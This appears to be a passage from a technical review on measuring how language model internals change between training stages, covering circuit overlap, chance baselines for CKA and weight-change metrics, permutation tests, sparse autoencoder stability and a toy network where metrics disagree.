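Some of the clearest evidence that an old mechanism can survive unseen comes from small synthetic models. In the early study *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count letters in generated strings. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's on strings that always had one more b than a. The model could solve this by counting a's as before and adding one.

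Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model at a low learning rate, and it lost much of its ability to count a's. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to restore the old task, the ability came back and performance on the new task fell. They call the deleted part a wrapper around an intact capability. Comparing outputs alone would have suggested that the capability was gone.

The strings were designed to make a wrapper sufficient, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can work this way, not that it usually does. In other small models, built to perform a known computation, attention patterns did change when the researchers removed the shortcut from the data and raised the learning rate.

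They also fine-tuned models trained on simple children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one of these models, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 training steps, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Fast relearning is weaker evidence than deletion because it doesn't locate the old mechanism, but it is easier to test on large models.

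### Circuits after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, extended edge scoring to reasoning models. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. The later model had been trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO or PPO) in three pairs and with DPO in the fourth. They estimated the effect of setting each edge to zero, using only problems that both models in a pair solved with answers of similar length.

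They report that reinforcement learning made the scores larger on average and spread them over more edges, while DPO had weak or inconsistent effects. For DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH problems, the average score rose by 4 to 19%, depending on how much of each answer they included. The scores' kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate, fell from 303–393 to 189–253. The rise in the average is less robust than the fall in kurtosis, since the same model's average score fell in three of the four settings on a set of college-level problems.

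Summaries like these can't show whether a circuit persisted. Two models could have the same average and kurtosis but rely on different edges, or use the same edges with different strengths. Zhang and colleagues also scored each model by how well it predicted its own answer, so the two models read different text. If reinforcement learning makes a model assign higher probability to its own answers, the scores can change even if it solves the problem the same way. Measuring the overlap between the two models' strongest edges on the same answers would be more informative, as would running the earlier model's circuit in the later one.

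### Inputs, scores and cut-offs

Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Replacing "Paris" with "Seattle" finds components that carry information about the city, and changing the country instead would give a different set. Even the choice of replacement token matters. Li and colleagues altered their inputs by replacing the important words with a mask token. When they used other tokens instead, the new rankings of edges correlated with the original at only 0.71 to 0.72, even though the models had not changed. A correlation of 0.7 between two training stages would therefore be weak evidence of change unless both stages used exactly the same inputs.

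A change in the output score alone can make two circuits look different. If training doubled the gap between a model's scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE" without changing anything else, every edge's effect on that gap would also double. A circuit defined as all edges with effects above a fixed value would grow, while one defined as the top 400 edges would stay the same. Many methods, including Wang and colleagues', also ignore the sign of an edge's effect. If further training turned an edge that supports the right answer into one that opposes it, the two circuits could still overlap perfectly.

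Researchers usually choose the cut-off for circuit size by judgement. Li and colleagues kept 400 edges because this preserved at least 90% of performance on their tasks, while Wang and colleagues kept 5%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models, and its circuits covered 30.9% of the edges in Pythia 70M but 2.8% in Pythia 1.4B. Circuits of such different sizes can't have a high Jaccard overlap, even if they compute the same thing. Tiny changes in score also move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit, so it is better to report overlap at several sizes.

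Circuits for unrelated behaviours should also overlap somewhat. Wang and colleagues' circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 strongest edges with their circuit for multiplication and division, 187 of the top 500 and 357 of the top 1,000. If two training stages share half of their strongest edges on one task, their circuits may therefore be no more alike than those for two different arithmetic tasks.

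## Baselines for deciding whether a measured change is large

The same raw score can reflect chance in one study and a real effect in another. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, and the sets of weights the two runs changed had a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. Unrelated runs would have reached only 0.22. Among the reinforcement learning runs that Zhu and colleagues compared, unrelated runs would overlap by about 0.43, because those runs changed more weights than the DPO runs did.

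Judging whether a measured change is large requires two reference values. The floor is the value a measure takes when nothing relevant has changed, and the ceiling is its value when the two models have nothing relevant in common. Both are easiest to use when similarity scores are converted to measures of change. For example, subtracting a CKA of 0.98 from 1 gives a change of 0.02.

Researchers should choose a floor and a ceiling before they see the results. The four floors and three ceilings described in this section allow at least twelve interpretations of the same number, so someone who chooses afterwards can usually find one that suits their hypothesis.

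### Floors

The easiest baseline to compute comes from storing the earlier model in a different number format and comparing it with the original, so that any difference is due to rounding. This baseline varies a lot between models. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) gave the full-precision and 4-bit versions of four models the same real protein sequences and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for each next amino acid. The divergence stayed low throughout for two of the models and grew along the sequence for ProtGPT2. For ProteinGLM, it was much higher than for the others and jumped after the first few tokens. The proteins that the quantized models generated had nearly the same predicted structures as those from the full-precision models, so the effect of rounding can be near zero on one measure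 and large on another. A baseline from one model or measure is therefore not much use for another.

The rounding used for the baseline should match the rounding applied to the checkpoints. If both checkpoints are stored as bf16 weights, a 4-bit copy gives a floor that is too high. The effect of rounding also depends on the measure. Rounding could greatly change the accuracy of Gao and Gao's models but hardly affected Duan's frozen probes.

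A second floor comes from running the same training stage again with a different seed. The distance between the two resulting models is the right floor for claims such as "training on data A changes the model differently from training on data B". It is not a floor for the distance between the earlier and the later model, because both runs contain the effect of the stage. It can, however, show how much of the movement is repeatable. Suppose each run moves the activations by a distance $d$, made up of a shared part and an independent part that depends on the seed, and the two results end up a distance $d'$ apart. Then the shared part accounts for

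$$1-\frac{d'^2}{2d^2}$$

of the squared movement. If each run moves the activations by 10 and the results lie 6 apart, the share is 82%. If they lie 14.1 apart, it is zero, and the two runs have nothing in common except the distance they travelled.

The third floor is random noise with the same norm as the weight delta. For each matrix, draw a matrix $R$ of independent Gaussian numbers and compute

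$$W'=W_0+\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F}\,R,$$

then round $W'$ to the format of the checkpoint. Matching the norm matrix by matrix matters because training changes some matrices, such as those in the normalization layers, far less than others.

Trained changes easily exceed this noise floor. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, noise of norm $f$ moves the layer's output for an activation $x$ by about $f\lVert x\rVert/64$, because the noise spreads over 4,096 input directions. A rank-one delta of the same norm whose input direction lines up with $x$ moves it by $f\lVert x\rVert$, 64 times as much. Exceeding the floor therefore shows that the changes line up with directions that activations commonly use. Nearly all training produces such changes, so exceeding the floor isn't evidence for anything specific to the stage.

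A short fine-tune on irrelevant data is a harder test, since it includes the changes that further training causes regardless of content. It needs the same optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and, if possible, prompt format as the stage being measured. Iyer and Shani's control run on the original sentences was a test of this kind. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. If the claim is that refusal training changed how a model handles harmful requests, a control trained on polite answers to harmless questions is better than one trained on encyclopedia articles, because it is also trained on the chat format.

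### Ceilings

Shuffling the inputs gives the first ceiling on the measured change. The researcher keeps both sets of activations but pairs each token's activation in one model with a random token's activation in the other. Any remaining similarity comes from the sizes of the two matrices and the shapes of the two activation distributions.

An untrained network with the same architecture gives a different ceiling for the measured change. It processes the same text, so "France" starts from the same embedding wherever it occurs, and nearby tokens still influence each other through random attention. Its similarity to the trained model therefore measures how much similarity the architecture and the text produce without any learning. The similarity of a separately pretrained model also reflects what any language model learns from a large body of text.

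Untrained networks can look more alike than trained ones, as Usama and Chang's baseline showed (a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). Suppose two training stages of one model score 0.90, a change of 0.10. Measured against the untrained networks, whose change is 0.136, the stage has covered 74% of the distance to the ceiling. Measured against separately trained models, it has covered 26%. (These figures are averages over models of different designs, so a real comparison would need its own untrained and separately trained copies.)

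Ding and colleagues used the distance between two separately pretrained BERTs as their threshold for a detectable change. For two training stages, that distance is a ceiling, and using it as the minimum makes a measure look insensitive. A fairer threshold would be the distance between BERTs that started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

### Chance overlap between sets of changed weights

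If one run changes a share $p$ of the weights and another, unrelated run changes a share $q$, the expected Jaccard overlap is about

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

If two runs change fractions $p=q=0.6$ of the weights, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance is $0.36/0.84\approx0.43$. For the one-sided overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues used, the chance level is the share of all weights that the other run changed. If that run changed 36.7% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is 36.7%.

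The last column of the table gives the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess.

| Runs compared | Measure | Observed | Chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds | One-sided | 60.5% | 36.7% | 0.38 |
| DPO, two datasets | One-sided | 67.1% | 36.7% | 0.48 |
| DPO and PRIME, with different data and seeds | One-sided | 59.1% | 23.0% | 0.47 |
| Five reinforcement learning runs, query matrices | Jaccard | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

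The first three rows come from Mukherjee and colleagues and the last from Zhu and colleagues. The second and third rows show how many of the sparser run's changes also appear in the denser run. The overlap was at least as far above chance when the data or the algorithm changed as when only the seed changed. This fits the view that the starting weights largely determine where changes appear. The comparison is rough, though, because the runs changed different shares of the weights and the third pair started from a different model.

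The two papers' results are also closer than they appear from the raw numbers. Converted to Jaccard similarity, the overlap between the two seeds is 0.43, against a chance level of 0.22. That is 0.27 of the way from chance to complete overlap, almost the same as the 0.26 of Zhu and colleagues.

Both chance levels assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is false in bf16, where the same update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one. Suppose half of the weights are small and change with probability 0.6, and the other half change with probability 0.134, so that each run changes 36.7% overall. Two otherwise independent runs would then have a one-sided overlap of 51%, not 37%. Rounding could therefore explain most of the apparent excess in the first row. A better null would shuffle the changed positions only among weights of similar magnitude in the same matrix.

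### Chance levels for cosine and CKA

The cosine between two random directions in $p$ dimensions averages zero and is typically within $1/\sqrt p$ of it. In 4,096 dimensions that is ±0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 between two steering vectors is far larger than random directions would give. But real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If a few directions dominate and the effective number of dimensions is 10, the typical cosine between unrelated vectors is ±0.32. The safest baseline for a steering vector is a set of vectors computed the same way from randomly assigned labels.

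CKA needs more care. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian activations with $n$ tokens and $p$ evenly used dimensions, linear CKA comes out at about

$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For $n$ tokens and $p$ dimensions, the baseline is $1/(1+n/p)$. With 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.80 for 1,000 tokens and 0.04 for 100,000. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives a more general form, $1/\sqrt{(1+q_X)(1+q_Y)}$, which reduces to this formula when $q_X$ and $q_Y$ both equal $n/p$.

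The 0.80 comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices. A token's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with an unrelated token is typically around ±64. With 1,000 tokens, the diagonal contributes $1{,}000\times4{,}096^2\approx1.7\times10^{10}$ to a matrix's squared norm, and the million or so other entries contribute about $0.4\times10^{10}$. When two unrelated models are compared, the diagonal entries are large and positive in both matrices, while the products of the other entries cancel in the sum. The score is therefore the diagonal's share of the squared norm, $1.7/2.1\approx0.80$.

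These are the chance levels of several measures for evenly spread Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions:

| Measure | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Shared nearest neighbours ($k=10$) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The last row gives the share of each token's 10 nearest neighbours that is the same in both models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the share expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ tokens, whatever the width of the model.

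The chance level of CKA is lower when activations are spread unevenly across dimensions, because it depends on the effective number of dimensions $D$ rather than the full number $p$. With $D=10$ and 1,000 tokens, the chance level is about 0.01. Laubrock's comparisons used 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, so their chance level could be anywhere from nearly 0 to 0.94, depending on how evenly the activations spread. Shuffling the texts and recomputing the score would show how far the high scores at the text tokens exceed chance.

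### Removing the bias

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the similarity matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. Then compute

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

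and divide by $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The second and third terms do the job of centering, which the usual procedure can't do without bringing the diagonal back in. For unrelated activations the result is close to zero and sometimes slightly negative. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked this with shuffled pairs of 25,000 inputs in layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, and debiased CKA was at most 0.00054. The ordinary version would give about 0.04 to 0.08 for evenly spread activations of that size. Each $H$ is an unbiased estimate, but their ratio isn't quite, and *Centered Kernel Distance* states that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists.

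Debiasing corrects only for the number of tokens. Even after debiasing, untrained networks can score high because they process the same text, and two models can score high because they share one enormous outlier token.

### Permutation tests

Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any similarity measure, without a formula for its bias:

1. Compute the score $s$ on the correctly paired activations.
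2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$, for a 5% significance level.
4. Report the $p$-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores that are at least $s$, divided by 201.
5. Report the calibrated similarity $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if it is negative.

In a Gaussian example, suppose two models share enough signal that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is $(4{,}096+250)/5{,}096\approx0.85$, which makes a weak relationship look very close. The shuffled scores are close to 0.80, and correcting for them gives $(0.853-0.804)/(1-0.804)\approx0.25$, the value expected with unlimited data. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the uncorrected score approaches 1 as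 the models get wider, however weak the signal.

The method also corrects for searching over layers. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match, the best of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. In simulations with unrelated activations, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. The correction applies the same shuffle to all layers, takes the maximum again, and compares the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair of layers separately isn't enough. When a researcher reports the layer where two checkpoints differ most, the floor must also be a maximum over layers.

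These corrections can greatly weaken a result. Earlier work had found that image and language models become more alike as they get more capable. On 1,024 image–caption pairs, Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. When they measured similarity by shared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

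Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable, which is false when several tokens come from the same text. If 8,000 tokens come from 1,000 sentences, shuffling individual tokens also destroys the resemblance between tokens of the same sentence, so the shuffled scores come out too low and the threshold is too easy to pass. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling whole groups of related rows or shuffling only within them. For activation measurements, the simplest solution is to take one token per text.

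For two stages of one model, though, a significant permutation test is almost useless. It rejects the hypothesis that the two sets of activations are unrelated, but researchers already expect them to be related. To test whether anything changed, the researcher needs a floor, which is the difference the measure would give if nothing had changed.

### Dictionaries trained twice on the same model

Researchers who match latents between two separately trained dictionaries need to know how many would match if the model hadn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder directions.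 They found that 42% of latents were shared in Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents per dictionary, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

If 38% of latents match between a base model and its chat version, and 42% match between two dictionaries trained on the base model with different seeds, the training stage accounts for four of the 62 percentage points that didn't match. Low agreement between seeds doesn't mean that the matches are accidental. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 131,000 others in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.07.

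The floor also depends on how the dictionaries were built. Agreement fell with more latents and with more active latents per token, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the developers of a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models that every dictionary in it had started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found such good matches between neighbouring layers. Using the same seed for both dictionaries when comparing training stages may produce extra matches for the same reason.

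Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the others. They used the same cosine threshold of 0.7 but applied it only to the latents' directions. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, layer type and matching rule all differ. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

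Separating stable from unstable latents allows a much sharper test than a single percentage. The test uses only latents that reappear in at least 95% of reruns on the earlier model, and looks for them in three dictionaries trained with new seeds on the later model. If the model hadn't changed, the probability that a given latent is missing from all three would be at most $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000, so one would expect about one false loss among 8,000 stable latents. Excluding the unstable latents matters less than it might seem, because they contribute less to the model's behavior. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and still found much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents of different runs also span much the same subspace, so it is better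 to compare them as a group, for example by principal angles.

Interpretable latents aren't evidence of learned computation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. They trained dictionaries on the activations, had a language model describe each sampled latent, and scored how well the description identified the tokens that activate it. In the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In a control where every token got a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance, so the text supplies much of the structure that the dictionaries find.

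In the random networks, latents usually responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, but the later layers of trained models had latents that responded to a wider range. A latent for the word "France" could therefore match between two training stages mainly because both models received that word as input. Matches among latents that respond to many different tokens are better evidence that something learned has survived.

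### The calibrated score

With a floor and a ceiling in hand, the calibrated score of a change is

$$c=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Suppose $1-\text{CKA}$, measured against the earlier model, is 0.02 after a training stage, 0.002 after only re-quantizing the earlier model, and 0.35 for a separately pretrained model. With re-quantization as the floor and the separately pretrained model as the ceiling, $c=0.018/0.348\approx0.05$, so the stage's change is about 5% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Gröger and colleagues' calibrated similarity is $1-c$ with a floor of zero and a ceiling measured on shuffled inputs.

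The same change of 0.02 gives quite different scores with other reference values:

| Floor | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Re-quantized model, 0.002 | Separately pretrained model, 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant fine-tune, 0.012 | Separately pretrained model, 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Re-quantized model, 0.002 | Untrained network, 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Irrelevant fine-tune, 0.012 | Untrained network, 0.10 | 0.09 |

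The right baseline depends on the claim. The first row is enough to show that the stage changed the activations. To show that the stage's particular data mattered, the floor must be the irrelevant fine-tune, and more than half of the measured change disappears against that floor. The untrained network is the right ceiling for measuring how much of what the earlier model learned has been lost.

For small changes, $1-\text{CKA}$ grows with the square of the change in the similarity matrices, so a stage that changes them twice as much scores about four times as high. The score therefore can't be read as the percentage of the mechanism that changed. Calibration also can't make a measure detect changes it ignores, such as the loss of a low-variance direction for CKA.

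The floor varies from run to run, so one measurement isn't enough. If three irrelevant fine-tunes change CKA by 0.007, 0.011 and 0.018, the average change is 0.012, as in the table, but the observed change of 0.02 is hardly larger than the highest of the three. The score of 0.02 could then easily be zero.

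## Why the metrics disagree and what each one misses

One metric can show a large change between two checkpoints while another shows a small one, even when both have a sensible floor and ceiling, because they respond to different kinds of change. A network with seven weights is small enough to show this by hand.

### Three changes to a seven-weight network

The network takes two numbers, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and computes

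$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot h+b).$$

In the earlier version, $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, $v=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, so the network outputs $x_1$ when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector $h$ stands in for a language model's activations. The network outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The behaviour of interest is that the network responds when $x_1$ is positive.

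Suppose further training produces one of these later versions:

- The rotated network has a $W$ that turns every input by 90 degrees, and $v$ turns with it to (0, 1). The two rotations cancel, so the output is the same for every input.
- The rewired network keeps $W$ but has $v=(0,1)$. It now responds to $x_2$.
- The silenced network differs only in $b$, which is −10. It outputs 0 on all four inputs.

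A probe for "$x_1$ is positive", fitted on the earlier network, has the direction (1, 0). The rotated network's activations are $(-x_2,x_1)$, so the frozen probe outputs $-x_2$ and does no better than chance. The steering vector for the same property is the average activation when $x_1$ is positive minus the average when it is negative, which is (2, 0). Adding it to the earlier network's activations when $x_1=-1$ raises the output from 0 to 1. The last three rows of the table show how much the same kind of intervention raises the output of each later network.

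| Metric | Rotated | Rewired | Silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the four inputs | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Update sparsity | 14% | 71% | 86% |
| Relative norm of the first layer's delta | 141% | 0% | 0% |
| Drift of the first layer's singular values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CKA of $h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of $h$, input by input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Refitted probe, AUC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
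| Earlier network's steering vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later network's own steering vector | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching $h$ from an input with $x_1=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight metrics rank the changes almost backwards. The only harmless change altered six of the seven weights, while the change that removed the behaviour altered one. The relative norm over all seven weights is large for the silenced network, at 577%. But 7 billion weights of typical size 0.01 have a norm of about 840, so a change of 10 in one of them would give a relative norm of about 1%.

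CKA is 1 in all three columns. CKA is invariant to rotation by design, and it misses the other two changes because they happen after $h$. The CKA between the outputs of the earlier and rewired networks is 0. Similarly, in a language model, a change in how one layer reads the residual stream can appear only in activations after that layer, so high CKA up to layer 15 gives no information about layer 16. CKA also misses the loss of a low-variance direction, as in the earlier deletion example.

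Comparing the frozen probe with the refitted one identifies the rotation. Neither probe registers the rewiring or the silencing.

The old steering vector fails in all three networks, including the one whose function is intact, so a failed transfer is ambiguous until the researcher also tries the later network's own vector. Even that test doesn't distinguish rewiring from silencing, but steering harder with the old vector does. At six times the strength, the old vector raises the silenced network's output from 0 to 1, because $-1+12-10=1$, while in the rewired network it has no effect at any strength. The silenced network still uses the old direction, but ordinary activations don't reach its threshold, so a researcher who steered only at the original strength would wrongly conclude that the mechanism was gone.

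A sparse dictionary can reconstruct a network's activations perfectly even when its latents no longer mean the same thing. For example, four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each coordinate, reconstruct $h$ exactly. They also reconstruct the rotated network's activations exactly, because a 90-degree turn maps the four directions onto each other. But the latent that used to respond to positive $x_1$ now responds to negative $x_2$. Crosscoders can make the opposite error by labelling a shared concept as new.

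Metrics of the same kind can also disagree. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models using both the cosine between matching weight matrices and the relative norm of the delta. If training doubled every weight in a matrix, the cosine would be 1 and the relative norm 100%. A single matrix can't show the reverse, a low cosine with a small relative norm, although the paper says the reverse can happen. If the delta is 10% as large as the original matrix, the cosine is at least about 0.995.

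### Layers that change and layers that matter

In a real model, nobody knows in advance what changed, so researchers can only check whether the metrics agree. Li and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are also the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation.

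They measured change in each layer in three ways:

- the KL divergence between each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, where attention weights set how much a token draws on each earlier token;
- CKA between the activations;
- the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer's activations and scores the resulting prediction.

Importance was measured by scoring every connection in the fine-tuned model with attribution patching, keeping the 400 strongest, and adding up their scores within each layer.

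CKA and the logit lens both showed most of the change in the later layers, and CKA showed it concentrated in roughly the last tenth. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, whereas attention change was spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

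This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. The paper compares the layer profiles by eye and gives no correlation between change and importance. The importance scores also don't separate connections very sharply. Replacing the top 400 connections with those from a corrupted input reduced the models' performance by 79 to 86%, but doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44 to 67%.

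The more serious problem is that the importance scores come from the fine-tuned model alone. They show what matters after training, not what training made more or less important. Suppose a model had three layers with these values:

| Layer | Change in activations (1 − CKA) | Importance before | Importance after | Change in importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
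| Late | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking the layers by how much their activations changed gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by importance after training. But the change in importance follows the change in activations perfectly. Li and colleagues' design can't distinguish this case from one in which the two kinds of change are unrelated. Running attribution patching on the starting model as well would distinguish them.

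Looking only at the later model also misses whatever became less important. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), eight of the 20 learned features whose activation shifted most in a fine-tuned model had become weaker, and none of these eight was among the later model's 20 most active features.

The metrics also disagree partly because they differ in scope. CKA at a late layer reflects changes accumulated across the whole network, while an attribution score applies to one connection.

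Li and colleagues' experiment on pairs of tasks avoids these problems because it intervenes on training. Fine-tuning on one task damaged performance on a different kind of task more when the two shared more of their important components. They then froze the shared components and trained the rest. In nine combinations of models and tasks, performance on the second task was 2 to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to important components affect performance even if the largest changes are elsewhere. However, freezing any large set of weights might limit the damage, and they report no run that froze a random set of the same size.

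### Other checkpoints measured in more than one way

Laubrock's results show that a tiny geometric difference can substantially change a model's behavior. CKA at the text tokens was high, but copying the text activations of Apertus's SFT model into the base model at layers 2 to 12 lowered the base model's sensitivity on textbook summaries from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33. This drop is 22 to 46% of the difference between the two checkpoints. In OLMo 2, the same operation had no such effect at any layer. CKA did not detect this difference between the two model families.

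Iyer and Shani compared how much a model's activations changed with how well it performed on later classification tasks. They further trained versions of Llama 3 8B on sentences with substitutes for some of the words. The models trained with substitutes for nouns, verbs and adjectives together moved furthest from the base model, with a mean CKA of 0.743. Those trained with substitutes for verbs alone stayed closest (0.810), but they had the best average accuracy in six of eight settings. About two thirds of this CKA gap also appears between the matching control models, so much of the extra movement had little to do with the substitutes.

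Two geometric measures can also conflict. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they selected the feed-forward neurons that best predicted it and found the subspace in which those neurons mainly varied. The overlap between the base and trained models' subspaces, measured as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, averaged 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while training on rewards or preferences mostly reuses the old geometry with different strengths.

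Their second measure supports a milder conclusion, and "rewriting" seems too strong a word for the change. The measure takes how well the base model's subspace separates examples with and without the behaviour in the trained model, and divides it by how well the trained model's own subspace separates them. After SFT this ratio was still between 0.81 and 0.97, even though the subspace had turned by about 25 degrees on average. Tsatsos's frozen probes similarly kept working after the safety direction rotated.

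Zhou found the reverse case, in which the coarse measures match and the computation differs. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, splits a base model $B$ and a later model $D$ at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. The score $Y$ is the gap between the later model's preferred next token and the base model's, in logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities). The interaction is

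$$C=\big[Y(D,D)-Y(D,B)\big]-\big[Y(B,D)-Y(B,B)\big],$$

where the first letter gives the source of the early layers and the second the source of the late layers. It measures how much better the later model's late layers work on top of its own early layers. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, swapping in the later model's late layers added 2.44 logits after its own early layers and 0.76 after the base model's, so $C$ was 1.68. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, was different. On mathematics prompts its late layers added 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after its own. A large late change can therefore depend heavily on changes in earlier layers or hardly at all.

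Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical answers in one of four formats. In one version, the prompt asked for the format in ordinary words; in the other, it used an invented code such as "::DAX::". Both versions followed the format at least 99.8% of the time, and their weight updates had nearly the same norm (9.2 to 9.7 in Qwen3 4B). However, the interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 higher in Llama 3.1 8B, although it varied a lot between seeds. An increase was expected because the base model's early layers had never learned what a code means, so the experiment is a good check that the method detects a dependence that output behaviour and update size miss.

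Zhou also fitted a rotation between the checkpoints on half of the prompts and applied it before swapping the layers. The average interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. So the case in the rotated column of the toy table is probably the least common between training stages, and the cases in the other two columns are more worrying.

### Should causal tests decide?

One view is that intervention should settle any question about what persists between training stages, because no other test shows how a model uses its internal variables. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tracks representations by cosine similarity and does not call its findings mechanistic, because a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm and a stable direction may have no causal role.

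*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the late layers of a single model arranged numbers neatly by size, but interventions showed that the model didn't use this arrangement to compare them. Layer 5, where the arrangement was weaker, did have a small effect on the answer. Moving its activation along the magnitude direction shifted the answer's probability by 0.028, compared with 0.007 for a random direction. A researcher who tracked the late-layer geometry across checkpoints would be measuring something this task doesn't depend on.

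The result of a causal test depends on how the intervention is done. Usama and Chang removed the directions that predicted correctness from Qwen2.5 1.5B and changed 5% of its answers, but switching off a single attention head changed up to 63%. The larger effect is mainly evidence that some heads matter for everything. Zhou's interaction kept only 3% of its size when scored on the same pair of tokens before the two models disagreed.

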